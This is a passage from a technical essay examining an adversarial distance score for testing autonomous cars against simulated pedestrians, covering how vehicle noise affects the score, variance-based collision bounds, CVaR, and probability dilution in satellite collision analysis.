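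Even then, the evidence would come only from simulation. In both papers, the score and the collision rate come from the same simulator, so an unrealistic model of braking or sensors could distort both in the same way and leave them in agreement. Cai Huang and Kurniawati suggest adding a small number of physical trials with a dummy or a robot pedestrian, but they leave how to combine the two kinds of results to future work.

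Neither paper varies the randomness in a car's behaviour while keeping everything else the same. The nine simple cars all had the same noise settings, the four driving systems differed in almost everything, and NEAT also changed its speed when the road was wet. The claim that a more erratic car gets a lower score is therefore supported by an argument but not by an experiment. Generating a colliding trajectory for the car with C = 1 took about three seconds with the computer-generated safe paths, so testing that car at ten noise levels, with 500 trajectories at each, would take just over four hours on one processor core.

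## How the score responds as the vehicle's uncertainty grows

Cai Huang and Kurniawati claim that if two cars differ only in the stochastic uncertainty in their motion and perception, the one with more uncertainty should have a lower SKD. They expect this even when the noise is symmetric, so that the car brakes too early as often as it brakes too late. If they are right, erratic driving already lowers the average, and a buyer does not need a separate measure of spread.

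The claim seems odd because symmetric noise normally doesn't change an average. In the earlier braking example, cars A and B both stopped after 10 metres on average, although B's stopping distance varied far more. Cai Huang and Kurniawati acknowledge this and answer that their method looks only for colliding trajectories as close as possible to the safe one. They write that "the symmetric effect is filtered out", because the search finds the crashes that need only a small change of path when the car brakes late, and passes over those that would take a long detour when it brakes early.

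This claim rests on a paragraph of reasoning rather than a proof. Whether the reasoning holds depends on how a method selects the close trajectories, which it could plausibly do in several ways.

### Five averages of one number

The following illustrative model does not come from the papers. Let X be the deviation, in metres, that would be just enough to cause a crash on a particular run. X follows a normal distribution with mean 2 metres and standard deviation s, so a larger s means a more erratic car. A negative X means the car would have hit the pedestrian even on the safe path.

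When the simple 2021 cars stop from full speed, random errors in their speed and braking give the stopping distance a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 metres.

| Method of averaging | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of X | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Mean size of the gap, ignoring its sign | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.33 | 2.91 |
| Closest of five draws | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.84 | below 0 | below 0 |
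| Mean of draws between 0 and 3 m | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.77 | 1.59 | 1.54 |
| The same, for a car with a mean of 1 m | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Deviation that succeeds 90% of the time | 2.00 | 2.64 | 3.28 | 4.56 | 5.84 |
| Deviation that succeeds 40% of the time | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.75 | 1.49 | 1.24 |

The plain mean of X stays the same as s grows, as the objection would suggest. But a path distance cannot be negative, so an adversary that could foresee every run exactly would deviate by X when X is positive and by zero when X is negative. Counting the negative values as zero gives averages of 2.01, 2.17 and 2.45 metres at s = 1, 2 and 3. The score would therefore rise slightly with noise, even though more runs would end in a crash with no deviation.

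#### A gap without a sign

The rise is steeper if a tester measures how far apart the car and the pedestrian end up and ignores which side of the pedestrian the car is on. A car that overruns the pedestrian's position by a metre then gets the same credit as one that stops a metre short. The size of X follows what *On the folded normal distribution* (2014) describes as the absolute value of a normal variable. "Folded" refers to the negative half of the curve, which this operation folds over onto the positive half. For a mean of μ, *Adversarial Sign-Corrupted Isotonic Regression* (2022) gives the average as

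E|X| = s √(2/π) e^(−μ²/(2s²)) + μ [1 − 2G(−μ/s)]

where G(z) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. With μ = 2 and s = 2, the two terms are 0.97 and 1.37, which add up to 2.33.

A tester cannot work out a car's mean stopping position and spread from this average alone. *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods* (2018) makes the same point about prediction errors, noting that a small mean with a large spread can give the same result as a large mean with a small spread. A car that on average stops exactly at the pedestrian, with a spread of 2.92 metres, also scores 2.33, even though it overruns the pedestrian half the time.

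*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) uses clearance distances to other road users but puts any run with physical overlap in a separate collision category. This simple remedy prevents an overrun from being counted as clearance.

#### The closest of several draws

The third row is closest to Cai Huang and Kurniawati's reasoning. The tester watches five runs and keeps the smallest deviation. On average, the smallest of five normal draws lies 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the average result is 2 − 1.16s, which falls as s grows, matching their prediction.

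The result also falls when the tester takes more draws. The smallest of 100 draws lies about 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so at s = 0.5, increasing the number of draws to 100 lowers the result from 1.42 to 0.75 metres without any change in the car. A test centre using this method would have to fix the number of draws.

The published formula averages all the colliding trajectories instead of keeping only the closest. The planner tries to make each one short, but it has to choose a route without information about how late the car will brake on that run, so it can choose the shortest plan but not the most favorable outcome.

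#### A cap on the distance

The fourth method averages every draw between zero and a cap of 3 metres and discards the rest. When the noise is high, the remaining draws are spread almost evenly between these limits, so their average approaches 1.5 metres. This lowers a score that starts at 2 metres and raises one that starts at 1 metre.

The cap also narrows the gap between the cars' scores. Their scores start a metre apart, but at s = 3 they are 1.54 and 1.46. If both cars were this erratic, a tester would have trouble ranking them, even though one still leaves a metre more room on average.

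#### A required collision rate

In the last method, the adversary commits to a deviation before it sees how the car brakes. It chooses the smallest deviation that succeeds with probability H. A deviation of d metres causes a crash whenever X is no larger than d, so the answer is

d = 2 + s × q(H)

where q(H) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability H. At H = 0.9, q is 1.28, and noise raises the score. At H = 0.4, q is −0.25, and noise lowers it. At exactly one half, q is zero and noise has no effect.

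To be sure of a collision, the adversary has to cause one even when the car brakes early, but if it is allowed to fail often, it only needs to cause one when the car brakes late.

### The general rule

Economists have studied the same question for risky investments. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, asked when one random quantity is more variable than another. Their basic operation is a mean-preserving spread, which moves some probability from the centre of a distribution to both tails without changing the mean.

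They proved that three descriptions of "more variable" are equivalent. The first is a series of such spreads, or the limit of one. The second is added noise that averages zero whatever the original value was. The third is that the average of every concave function, meaning one whose graph bends downwards, falls or stays the same. The average of a convex function, whose graph bends upwards, therefore rises or stays the same.

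The step from noise to averages is short. Fix the original value at x and add noise Z with an average of zero. For a concave function U, Jensen's inequality gives

E[U(x + Z)] ≤ U(x)

because the loss on the low side outweighs the gain on the high side. Averaging both sides over all values of x gives the result. Rothschild and Stiglitz work with quantities in a bounded range, which a normal variable does not have, but this step needs only that the averages exist.

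The rule accounts for the first three rows of the table. A straight line is both concave and convex, so the plain mean doesn't change. The absolute value is a convex function, so its average rises. The minimum of several numbers is a concave function of those numbers, so its average falls.

The rule doesn't apply to the other rows, because discarding draws or taking a percentile doesn't give the average of a fixed function. Recording values below 0 as 0 and values above 3 as 3, instead of discarding them, would give a fixed function, but it would bend upward at 0 and downward at 3. For smooth functions that bend both upward and downward, Rothschild and Stiglitz show that spreading out the distribution can raise the average and spreading it further can lower it.

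#### Why symmetric braking errors are not symmetric in metres

The same rule provides an argument for the 2021 claim, although Cai Huang and Kurniawati do not use this argument. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, which is a convex function. A simple 2021 car needs 9.92 metres to stop from full speed. If it travels 1 metre per second slower on half its runs and 1 metre per second faster on the other half, it needs 7.68 or 12.44 metres, an average of 10.06.

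Braking errors have a similar effect. A car that brakes 10% too hard on half its runs and 10% too softly on the rest needs 10.02 metres on average. Symmetric errors in the controls therefore slightly reduce the average room left, and this loss would appear even in a plain mean. The losses are only 0.14 and 0.10 metres, much smaller than the effects of the averaging method in the table.

#### Rare failures

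One half is the dividing line for H only because the normal distribution is symmetric. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that after a single mean-preserving spread, the cumulative curves of the old and new distributions cross once. Percentiles below the crossing fall and those above it rise, but the crossing can be anywhere. After several spreads, the curves may cross more than once.

Suppose a car always needs a deviation of 2 metres. After a software change, it needs 2.2 metres on nine runs out of ten, but on the tenth it detects the pedestrian late and needs only 0.2 metres. The mean is still 2 metres. If H is above 10%, the adversary has to plan for 2.2 metres, so the new software appears safer, but if H is 10% or below, the required deviation drops to 0.2 metres.

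This failure is more worrying than the symmetric case, because a safety test should find occasional late detection. A threshold of 40%, which handles normal noise as Cai Huang and Kurniawati expect, would give this car a better score for being erratic.

### The 2021 planner

The 2021 method does not match any single row of the table because noise affects its two stages differently. Its planner first weighs the chance of a collision against a penalty for straying. Cai Huang and Kurniawati then keep only the colliding trajectories that fall within a maximum distance.

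Averaging only the deviations that cause collisions favours the paper's claim. Suppose the adversary ignores the penalty and tries every deviation from 0 to 3 metres equally often. Without noise, only deviations between 2 and 3 metres hit the 2-metre car, and they average 2.5 metres. With s = 1, some smaller deviations also cause collisions and some larger ones fail to, and the average falls to 2.13 metres. With s = 2, it falls to 1.84. For the 1-metre car, the average falls from 2.00 to 1.85 and then to 1.73. The average of capped draws, by contrast, does not fall for both cars.

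Planning can push the other way. Suppose a collision is worth 100 points and each metre of deviation costs w points. An adversary that has to commit in advance chooses the d with the highest value of

100 × G((d − 2)/s) − w × d

The table shows its choice for two penalties, both invented.

| Penalty per metre | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2.00 m | 3.02 m | 3.66 m |
| 30 points | 2.00 m | 2.70 m | 0 m |

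With the small penalty, the adversary accepts extra distance to ensure a collision, so noise raises the distance. With the larger penalty, the same happens at first. At s = 1, however, the penalty for making a collision likely outweighs the gain, so the adversary stays on the safe path and collides only if the car fails to stop. This happens in about one run in 44, and each such collision has a distance of zero.

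The real planner penalizes straying at every step and can change its plan during a run, so these figures are not estimates of the SKD. But they show that the claim depends on the size of the penalty. With a 3-metre cap, the adversary with the small penalty would settle at 3 metres for both levels of noise, and more noise would not change the score while the adversary stayed there.

### The 2024 planner

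CAT most resembles the rule that requires a certain collision rate. This rate is the threshold H, which Ang and Kurniawati do not specify. A high H would give an erratic car a higher score, contrary to the 2021 claim.

The match is not exact, because the adversary need not use the whole limit. If the pedestrian edges towards the car and the run ends on contact, the path includes only the distance covered by then. A run with late braking could therefore produce a short path even under a wide limit. The formula for d describes the other extreme, in which the pedestrian has to make the whole sidestep before it is clear how the car will brake.

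A low threshold would fit the 2021 claim better and would also reveal the late-detection failure in the example above, but it requires more computing. In the model, an adversary with a collision-rate threshold of 10% needs about 5,000 attempts to produce 500 collisions, compared with about 560 at a threshold of 90%.

Zanardi and colleagues use a threshold of this kind in their safety margin, where the misbehaviour has to cause a collision with more than a "non-negligible" probability ε. They call the choice of ε arbitrary and say that it usually made no difference in their experiments, because the collision probability rose sharply around a certain level of misbehaviour. The model behaves the same way when s is small. At s = 0.1, the deviations for H = 0.1 and H = 0.9 are 1.87 and 2.13 metres, but at s = 1 they are 0.72 and 3.28 metres. The choice of threshold therefore matters much more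 for an erratic car than for a predictable one, so Zanardi and colleagues' experience gives little reassurance to a tester who wants to compare the two.

### An adversary that replans

Both ANU adversaries watch the car and revise their plans, which changes how much noise matters. Suppose the randomness in X has two independent parts. The pedestrian sees the effect of the first before committing, for example because the car has visibly started braking, but the second comes too late to respond to. If the first has a standard deviation of 0.8 metres and the second 0.6 metres, the total standard deviation is √(0.8² + 0.6²), or 1 metre.

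The pedestrian can adjust fully for the first part, moving farther when the car brakes early and less far when it brakes late. These adjustments cancel out over many runs, so only the second part affects the average. With H = 0.9, the average deviation is 2 + 0.6 × 1.28, or 2.77 metres, compared with 3.28 metres for a pedestrian who commits at the start. With H = 0.4, the averages are 1.85 metres with replanning and 1.75 metres without it. Replanning therefore weakens the effect of noise, whether the noise raises or lowers the average.

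Changes to the plan during a run can also bias the score upward, because a pedestrian cannot undo a step. Suppose the pedestrian moves 2.5 metres towards the car, and the car then brakes so late that 1.5 metres would have been enough. Walking back does not lower the score, because the Fréchet distance depends on the largest gap, which still includes the 2.5 metres. The largest of several numbers is a convex function of them, so the average largest gap tends to increase as the plan varies more during a run.

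A one-number model can't determine which of these effects would dominate in a real test, because the answer depends on when the adversary learns about the car's behaviour and how much of the crossing is left by then.

### Noise the adversary does not know about

So far, the adversary has known how erratic the car is. If it instead assumes a spread of 0.5 metres for every car and requires a 90% collision rate, it plans for 2.64 metres each time. It then succeeds on 90% of attempts when the true spread is 0.5 metres, 74% when it is 1 metre, and 63% when it is 2 metres. If the tester discards the misses and repeats the run until there are enough collisions, all three cars score 2.64.

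The braking errors that the 2021 adversary left out are a real example, though probably a minor one, because the speed errors cause nearly all the variation in stopping distance. The 2021 claim therefore holds only if the adversary's model includes the noise or the adversary detects it during the run.

Cai Huang and Kurniawati's remedy, a model with more uncertainty, could change the score even of a car that isn't erratic. Suppose a car always needs a deviation of exactly 2 metres, but the tester thinks the spread is 1 metre. With H = 0.9, the adversary plans for 3.28 metres, and the score credits the car with 1.28 metres of room it doesn't have. With H = 0.4, the adversary plans for 1.75 metres and misses every time, unless it learns from what it observes. Car C in the earlier braking example also looked erratic because of the tester's ignorance.

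### Cars that are hard to hit

The model also assumes that any deviation larger than X causes a crash, but a real pedestrian can deviate so much that they cross before the car arrives. Similarly, in simulations by Zanardi and colleagues, very strong misbehaviour occasionally avoided a collision, although more misbehaviour led to more collisions on average.

To allow for this, suppose the pedestrian hits the car only by ending up within 0.9 metres (about half a car's width) of the right place. The right place is on average 2 metres from the safe path, with a standard deviation of s. The pedestrian's best strategy is to aim for the average position.

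| Spread s | Best possible collision rate | Attempts for 500 collisions | Planned distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 93% | about 540 | 2 m |
| 1 m | 63% | about 790 | 2 m |
| 2 m | 35% | about 1,440 | 2 m |

The noise affects only the number of attempts and leaves the distance unchanged. If the tester requires an 80% collision rate, no plan reaches it once s exceeds about 0.7 metres. The score then depends on how the tester treats failed searches.

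Being hard to hit on purpose is of doubtful value in a car. Pedestrians avoid cars partly by judging where the cars will be, so the unpredictability that thwarts an attacker may also make the car harder for pedestrians to avoid.

A tester could report the number of attempts next to the distance. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving planners, similarly reports how far a planner's intended path shifts when a hazard appears separately from the car's clearance from the hazard. It does not treat a larger shift as safer, because the path may shift in an unsuitable direction.

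### Cars that slow down when unsure

Cai Huang and Kurniawati's claim applies when all other conditions are the same. Driving software may change those conditions by responding to its own uncertainty, as NEAT seems to have done on the wet road.

TF++ explicitly accounts for uncertainty by averaging possible target speeds, weighted by its confidence in each. If it assigns equal confidence to stopping and to driving at 29 kilometres per hour, its target is 14.5. With the braking of the simple 2021 cars, halving the speed cuts the stopping distance from 9.3 metres to 2.3.

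If the mean of X in the model rises by k metres for every extra metre of spread, the closest of five draws becomes 2 + (k − 1.16)s, so the score rises with uncertainty when k is above 1.16. With a required collision rate of 40%, the score rises when k is above 0.25. Reversing the effect therefore takes much less caution under the second method than under the first.

A rising score is correct in such a case, because the car does leave more room. So a tester cannot infer from the score whether a car is predictable or erratic.

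### An experiment to test the claim

The 2021 claim should hold when the adversary's model includes the noise, the adversary accepts collisions that are far from certain, and deviating farther to make them more certain would gain it little. The claim is likely to fail when the adversary requires reliable collisions, and the score may not change at all when the adversary's model omits the noise. The simple braking cars are well suited to testing this because a researcher can change only their noise.

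Zanardi and colleagues took a standard simulated driver and made two worse versions, one that reacted to everything 0.2 seconds late and one that ignored anything more than 10 metres away. All three drove in the same kinds of scenarios, and the impaired drivers generally had smaller safety margins. The comparison does not test the claim about symmetric noise, because a delay always makes the driver late. A proper test would replace the delay with timing errors in both directions.

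The researcher would take one braking rule, such as C = 1.15, and multiply its published speed and braking errors by 0, 1, 2 and 3. Since larger errors slightly lengthen the average stop, the researcher should adjust C in half of the tests to keep the average room constant, and leave it unchanged in the other half, as Cai Huang and Kurniawati's wording implies. Comparing the two halves would show how much of any fall in the score comes from the physics of braking and how much from the search for close trajectories.

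Each noise level needs two adversaries, one that models the correct noise and one that always assumes the published level. If the claim is right for the reason given, the first adversary should produce scores that fall as the noise increases. If the second produces the same scores, it must be learning about the noise during the run. A further series should vary the distance penalty in the 2021 planner and H in CAT, for example at 20%, 50% and 80%, because the model predicts these settings can reverse the result.

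The claim also covers perception, but the simple cars do not test this because they measure their distance from the pedestrian without error. Two versions with random measurement errors would test it. One should have ordinary symmetric errors and the other should occasionally miss the pedestrian for half a second, with C adjusted so that both leave the same amount of room on average.

The usual 500 trajectories per score should be enough to detect moderate effects. For the machine-learning controller with generated safe paths, Cai Huang and Kurniawati report a 95% confidence interval of ±0.08 metres. If results for the braking cars vary by a similar amount, a difference of more than about 0.11 metres between two noise levels would be unlikely to come from sampling alone. Using the same safe paths at every noise level would prevent differences between paths from obscuring the effect, although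 the result would apply only to those paths. The researcher should also keep every failed attempt, because a tripling in the number of attempts would be a finding even if the score stayed level.

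## What an average distance says about the chance of a collision

The distance score is a length in metres, but a buyer wants to know how likely a crash is. Cai Huang and Kurniawati connect the two with a theorem, and describe the SKD as inversely proportional to an upper bound on the probability that a small change turns a safe path into a colliding one. The theorem is correct, but its bound also depends on the variance of the distances, which the score leaves out.

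### The theorem

Let D be the Fréchet distance between a safe trajectory and a colliding trajectory generated from it, both drawn at random in the way the test draws them. Let δ be the true average of D, which the SKD estimates, and let η be a distance smaller than δ. The theorem is

P(D ≤ η) ≤ [Var(D) + 2ηδ] / [Var(D) + δ²]

The proof uses the Paley–Zygmund inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can fall far below its average. To derive it, split the average into the part from small distances and the part from larger ones:

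δ = E[D × 1(D ≤ η)] + E[D × 1(D > η)]

Here 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The small distances contribute at most η, so the larger ones must contribute at least δ − η. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also puts a ceiling on what the larger ones contribute:

E[D × 1(D > η)] ≤ √( E[D²] × P(D > η) )

The ceiling must therefore be at least δ − η. Squaring both sides and writing E[D²] as Var(D) + δ² gives

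P(D > η) ≥ (δ − η)² / [Var(D) + δ²]

Subtracting this from 1 gives an upper bound on P(D ≤ η) whose numerator is Var(D) + 2ηδ − η². Cai Huang and Kurniawati drop the −η², which loosens the bound slightly and gives the published form.

The probability in the theorem applies to the pairs of paths that the test produces, and it covers only the collisions that the planner finds. It is not the chance that a pedestrian on a real street gets hit, because real pedestrians do not choose their paths as the planner does.

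### Why more runs do not help

Cai Huang and Kurniawati give two reasons for leaving the variance out of the score. One is that a variance is harder to estimate than an average. The other is that, because D is bounded, a tester can make Var(D) as small as necessary by generating more trajectories.

The second reason depends on confusing two variances. The variance of the average of n independent distances is Var(D)/n, which shrinks as n grows. Var(D) measures how much the individual distances differ from one another, and more runs give a more accurate estimate of it but don't reduce it. Because D is bounded, its variance is finite, but it isn't necessarily small. Distances between 0 and 6 metres can have a variance as high as 9 square metres.

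The published results for the machine-learning controller show the difference. If the 500 pairs of paths behind each score are independent, the score's 95% confidence interval extends 1.96σ/√500 on either side, where σ is the standard deviation of the distances, so σ can be calculated from the interval's width. The table uses η = 0.5 metres.

| | Generated safe paths | Real safe paths |
|---|---|---|
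| Score | 2.31 ± 0.08 m | 5.70 ± 0.18 m |
| Standard deviation of the distances | 0.91 m | 2.05 m |
| Bound from the 2021 theorem | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Bound from Cantelli's inequality | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Probability if the distances were normal | 0.02 | 0.006 |

With 50,000 pairs instead of 500, the first interval would narrow to ±0.008 metres, but the standard deviation would still be about 0.91 metres and the theorem's bound would still be about 0.51.

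The mistake affects a simplified bound in the same paper. Cai Huang and Kurniawati write that if Var(D) is at most 2η, the probability is at most 2(η/δ² + η/δ), which no longer contains the variance. At η = 0.5, this requires a variance of at most 1 square metre. The distances from the generated paths meet this condition, with a variance of 0.83. Those from the real paths have a variance of 4.2, which is too high, and extra runs would not change that. Applying the simplified bound to the real paths gives 0.21, which is lower than the 0.27 that the theorem supports.

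A tester could reduce the variance by averaging the distances in batches and treating each batch as one observation. But the theorem would then bound the chance that a batch has a low average, while the risk to a pedestrian depends on the distance in a single run.

Cai Huang and Kurniawati nearly identify the problem. They note that the number of samples needed to make the variance small differs between cars because the variance depends on each car's uncertainty. This dependence is a good reason to report the variance.

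Estimating the variance should not be an obstacle, since the researchers must already have done it to calculate their confidence intervals. With 500 independent, normally distributed distances, the estimated standard deviation is accurate to within about 6%. It is probably less accurate here because the 500 pairs share five safe paths, but the same problem affects the average.

### Cantelli's tighter bound

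The Cauchy–Schwarz step works better when applied to D − η, the amount by which a distance exceeds the limit, than to D itself. The result is Cantelli's inequality:

P(D ≤ η) ≤ Var(D) / [Var(D) + (δ − η)²]

If every distance is exactly 2.31 metres, the variance is zero and no pair can be within 0.5 metres. Cantelli's bound is then correctly zero, while the 2021 bound is still 0.43. The 2021 bound reduces to 2η/δ in this case, which is the only one where it is inversely proportional to the score.

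No bound based only on the average and variance can be tighter than Cantelli's. Suppose 20.3% of a car's distances are 0.5 metres and the rest are 2.77 metres. Their average is 2.31 metres and their standard deviation is 0.91 metres, the same as for the machine-learning controller with generated paths, and the chance of a distance of 0.5 metres or less is 20.3%, exactly Cantelli's bound. The controller's distances are probably not distributed this way, but its published score and interval are consistent with such a distribution.

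Suppose two cars both score 3 metres, but the standard deviation of the distance is 0.5 metres for the steady car and 2 metres for the variable one. At η = 0.5, Cantelli's bound is 0.25 / (0.25 + 6.25), or 0.04, for the steady car and 4 / (4 + 6.25), or 0.39, for the variable one. If its standard deviation stayed at 2 metres, the variable car would need a score of 10.5 metres to lower its bound to 0.04.

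A bound of 0.39 does not mean that the variable car is dangerous. If 80% of its distances were 2 metres and 20% were 7 metres, its average would be 3 metres and its standard deviation 2 metres, yet no distance would be below 2 metres. The average and standard deviation would be the same if 39% were 0.5 metres and 61% were 4.6 metres, but the car would then often be half a metre from a collision. Publishing the variance would help, but it would not show whether the unusual distances are short or long.

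#### Why the short distances matter most

To calculate the chance of a collision from distances, the tester also needs to know how far pedestrians deviate from their intended paths. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of deviating by at least d metres is e^(−d/0.3), so the average deviation is 0.3 metres. Suppose also that every deviation is in the direction that leads to a collision if the pedestrian goes far enough.

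If a car always leaves 3 metres, the chance of a crash is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. If another car leaves 1 metre on half its runs and 5 metres on the other half, its average is also 3 metres, but its chance of a crash is about 1 in 56. Nearly all of that risk comes from the runs with 1 metre. The extra 2 metres on the other runs remove almost no risk, because the risk at 3 metres is already close to zero.

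### Low quantiles and conditional value at risk

One fix is to report a low quantile of the distances. For example, 5% of colliding trajectories have distances at or below the 5% quantile. The steady and variable cars both score 3 metres, but if their distances followed lognormal distributions, which have no negative values, the 5% quantile would be 2.25 metres for the steady car and 0.92 metres for the variable one.

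A quantile ignores how short the distances below it are. Suppose two cars each have 500 distances. The 25 shortest are all 1 metre for the first car, while for the second car 20 are 0.1 metres and five are 1 metre. The 5% quantile, taken as the 25th shortest distance, is 1 metre for both.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure common in finance, is the average of the worst outcomes. At the 5% level, it would be the average of the 25 shortest distances, which is 1 metre for one car and 0.28 metres for the other. It would be 2.11 metres for the steady car and 0.73 metres for the variable car.

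Both measures need more runs than the mean because they depend mostly on the few shortest distances. The next table shows roughly how many independent runs each would need to match the precision of a mean from 500 runs if the distances were normally distributed.

| Measure | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Mean | 500 |
| 5% quantile | 2,200 |
| 5% CVaR | 3,000 |
| 1% quantile | 7,000 |
| 1% CVaR | 10,500 |

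At the pace of the slowest 2021 test, 3,000 runs would take about 2.3 hours on four processor cores, but a test centre might not need that much precision. On the same assumptions, the 500 existing runs with generated paths would give the machine-learning controller's 5% quantile to within about 0.17 metres and its CVaR to within 0.20 metres.

Some mathematical guarantees for CVaR estimates don't assume a normal distribution. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, prove that the probability of an error of a given size falls exponentially as the sample grows, even when extreme values are fairly common. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) concludes that CVaR needs more samples than a quantile when the tolerated error is greater than 1. A distance score needs errors well below 1 metre, and for errors that small,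 the calculation that assumes a normal distribution suggests about a third more runs.

The size of the test area limits the distances in a test, so the bounded case in *Estimation of Spectral Risk Measures* (2019) fits best. One version of its guarantee requires the probability density to stay above some minimum throughout the tail. The car in the earlier example that occasionally detects a pedestrian late could violate this condition, because its short and long distances might have a gap between them. A tester should therefore look at the individual short distances as well as their average.

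CVaR can be unreliable when it is estimated from very few samples. *MMD-OPT* (Sharma and Singh, 2024) compared ways for an autonomous car to plan around a handful of predicted paths for another vehicle. Its own measure, which compares whole distributions, led to safer plans than CVaR for the same number of predictions. This is less of a problem for a safety test with hundreds of simulated runs than for a car planning in real time.

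### Collision probability is an average too

A collision probability is the expectation of a variable that equals 1 if there is a collision and 0 if there isn't. Sharma and Singh use this idea for one of their risk estimates, the share of predicted paths that lead to a collision.

If a variable equals 1 when a car collides and 0 otherwise, its average is the collision probability p. This average determines the variable's whole distribution, including its variance, p(1 − p). Average distance doesn't determine the spread of distances in this way, so two cars with the same average distance can have different spreads.

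The spread of the car's motion still affects the probability of a collision, sometimes in an unexpected way. Suppose a pedestrian walks across the path of a moving car. When the pedestrian reaches the car's line of travel, the car is on average 2 metres short of the crossing point. Its position varies between runs, following a normal distribution, and the two collide if the car is within 1 metre of the crossing point in either direction. The table compares this crossing with a pedestrian who stands in the lane while the car brakes. For the standing pedestrian, any final gap below 1 metre is a collision, including when the car runs past the pedestrian's position.

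| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.5 m | 1 m | 2 m | 4 m | 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision while crossing | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Collision while standing in the lane | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

A larger spread always makes a collision with the standing pedestrian more likely, because the car cannot avoid the pedestrian by braking even later. For the crossing pedestrian, the probability of a collision rises until the spread reaches about 1.9 metres, then falls. Up to that point, extra spread puts the car in the 2-metre collision zone more often. Beyond it, extra spread mostly puts the car past the zone or far short of it.

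### Probability dilution

Satellite operators call this fall probability dilution. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, explain how it arises when two satellites pass close to each other. An operator estimates both orbits from imperfect tracking data and calculates the probability that the satellites will collide. Beyond a certain point, worse tracking data lowers this probability. Taken literally, this would mean an operator could make a satellite safer by tracking it less accurately.

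Let R be the combined radius of the two satellites and S the standard deviation of the error in each direction across their line of approach. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the calculated probability is only

1 − e^(−R²/(2S²))

When S is ten times R, the highest chance of collision the operator can calculate is 0.5%, so the calculated chance of safety is always at least 99.5%. Balch and colleagues say that ratios above ten are normal, because satellites are metres across while the errors are usually hundreds of metres.

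#### Random motion and ignorance

The calculation is right when the motion itself is random. Balch and colleagues imagine two satellites that are certain to collide, one of which is tumbling and has a thruster that can fire only in a random direction. A stronger push makes a miss more likely, so more randomness does reduce the risk.

The same is true of the car at the crossing. If its position really varies by 8 metres instead of 2, it hits that pedestrian on 10% of runs instead of 24%. But for a pedestrian who leaves an average gap of 10 metres, the same increase in spread raises the chance of a collision from about 3 in a million to almost 5%. A test with only the closer pedestrian would therefore rate the more erratic car as safer.

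The calculation is misleading when the spread describes the tester's uncertainty. Suppose the car is always 0.5 metres from the crossing point when the pedestrian gets there, so it hits the pedestrian every time. A tester who has hardly observed the car estimates a gap of 2 metres, with a standard error of 8 metres. The calculated collision probability is 10%. If the tester knew even less and used a standard error of 16 metres, the calculated probability would fall to 5%, even though the car would still hit the pedestrian every time.

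Balch and colleagues call this false confidence, and they prove that it can arise whenever someone uses an ordinary probability distribution to represent uncertainty about a fixed quantity. Their proof takes a region around the true value that is so small that the distribution assigns it little probability. The distribution therefore assigns a high probability to the false statement that the true value lies outside the region. This matters in practice when people care whether a value lies outside a small region, as they do with "no collision", because the positions that cause a collision cover a small region.

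A Bayesian statistician could reply that a low probability is reasonable when the data are vague. Most pairs of satellites with poorly known orbits miss each other, so the probabilities may be accurate on average over many encounters. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) points out that the standard calculation corresponds to a flat prior, which treats every separation as equally plausible before the data arrive. Whether the probabilities are accurate on average depends on how well that assumption matches real encounters. Even if it matches well, a low probability from poor data is not evidence that a particular satellite is safe, and it is a weak reason to stop collecting data.

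Setting a very low alarm threshold only partly solves the problem. A NASA team that monitors close approaches treats a calculated collision probability above 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ as high risk. Balch and colleagues find that, for two satellites heading for a direct hit, this threshold triggers an alarm 91.2% of the time when S is ten times R, 64.8% of the time when S is twenty times R, and never when S is more than about 34 times R.

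#### Keeping the two kinds of uncertainty apart

Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a region around each satellite that contains its true position with a known level of confidence, and acting if the regions overlap. They calculate that regions extending four standard deviations would keep the rate of collisions below 0.23%. The operator could also collect more data to shrink the regions before deciding. Worse data makes the regions larger, so it can only make an alarm more likely.

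A vehicle tester can report the range of possible collision probabilities instead of their average. Suppose the car's position at the crossing varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the tester does not know whether the average gap is 0, 2 or 4 metres. The collision probability is 95% if the gap is 0, 2% if it is 2 metres, and almost zero if it is 4 metres. Averaging these gives 33%, which is wrong for all three. Reporting the range would show that the tester needs to observe the car for longer, which in a simulator takes only computing time.

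### How recent measures handle uncertainty

Several measures from 2025 and 2026 include uncertainty explicitly, but in different ways. None measures how far a pedestrian would have to change course, so they cannot directly replace the distance score.

#### Risk from predicted positions

*Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles from Spatio-Temporal Probabilistic Occupancy Heatmaps* (Wang, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) introduces the probabilistic occupancy risk assessment (PORA), which rates an autonomous car's planned path. A neural network divides the road into cells and predicts the probability that other road users will occupy each cell at several future times. PORA then places a box around the car, making the box longer as the car's stopping distance increases. It multiplies each cell's occupancy probability by the chance that a road user there would collide with the car. That chance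 equals 1 in a core area close to the car and falls towards the edge of the box.

PORA also adjusts for movement by multiplying each cell's risk by e^(β(ΔP − 1)), where ΔP is the change in the cell's occupancy probability from one time step to the next and β is a constant set by calibration. The score is the highest adjusted risk in any cell.

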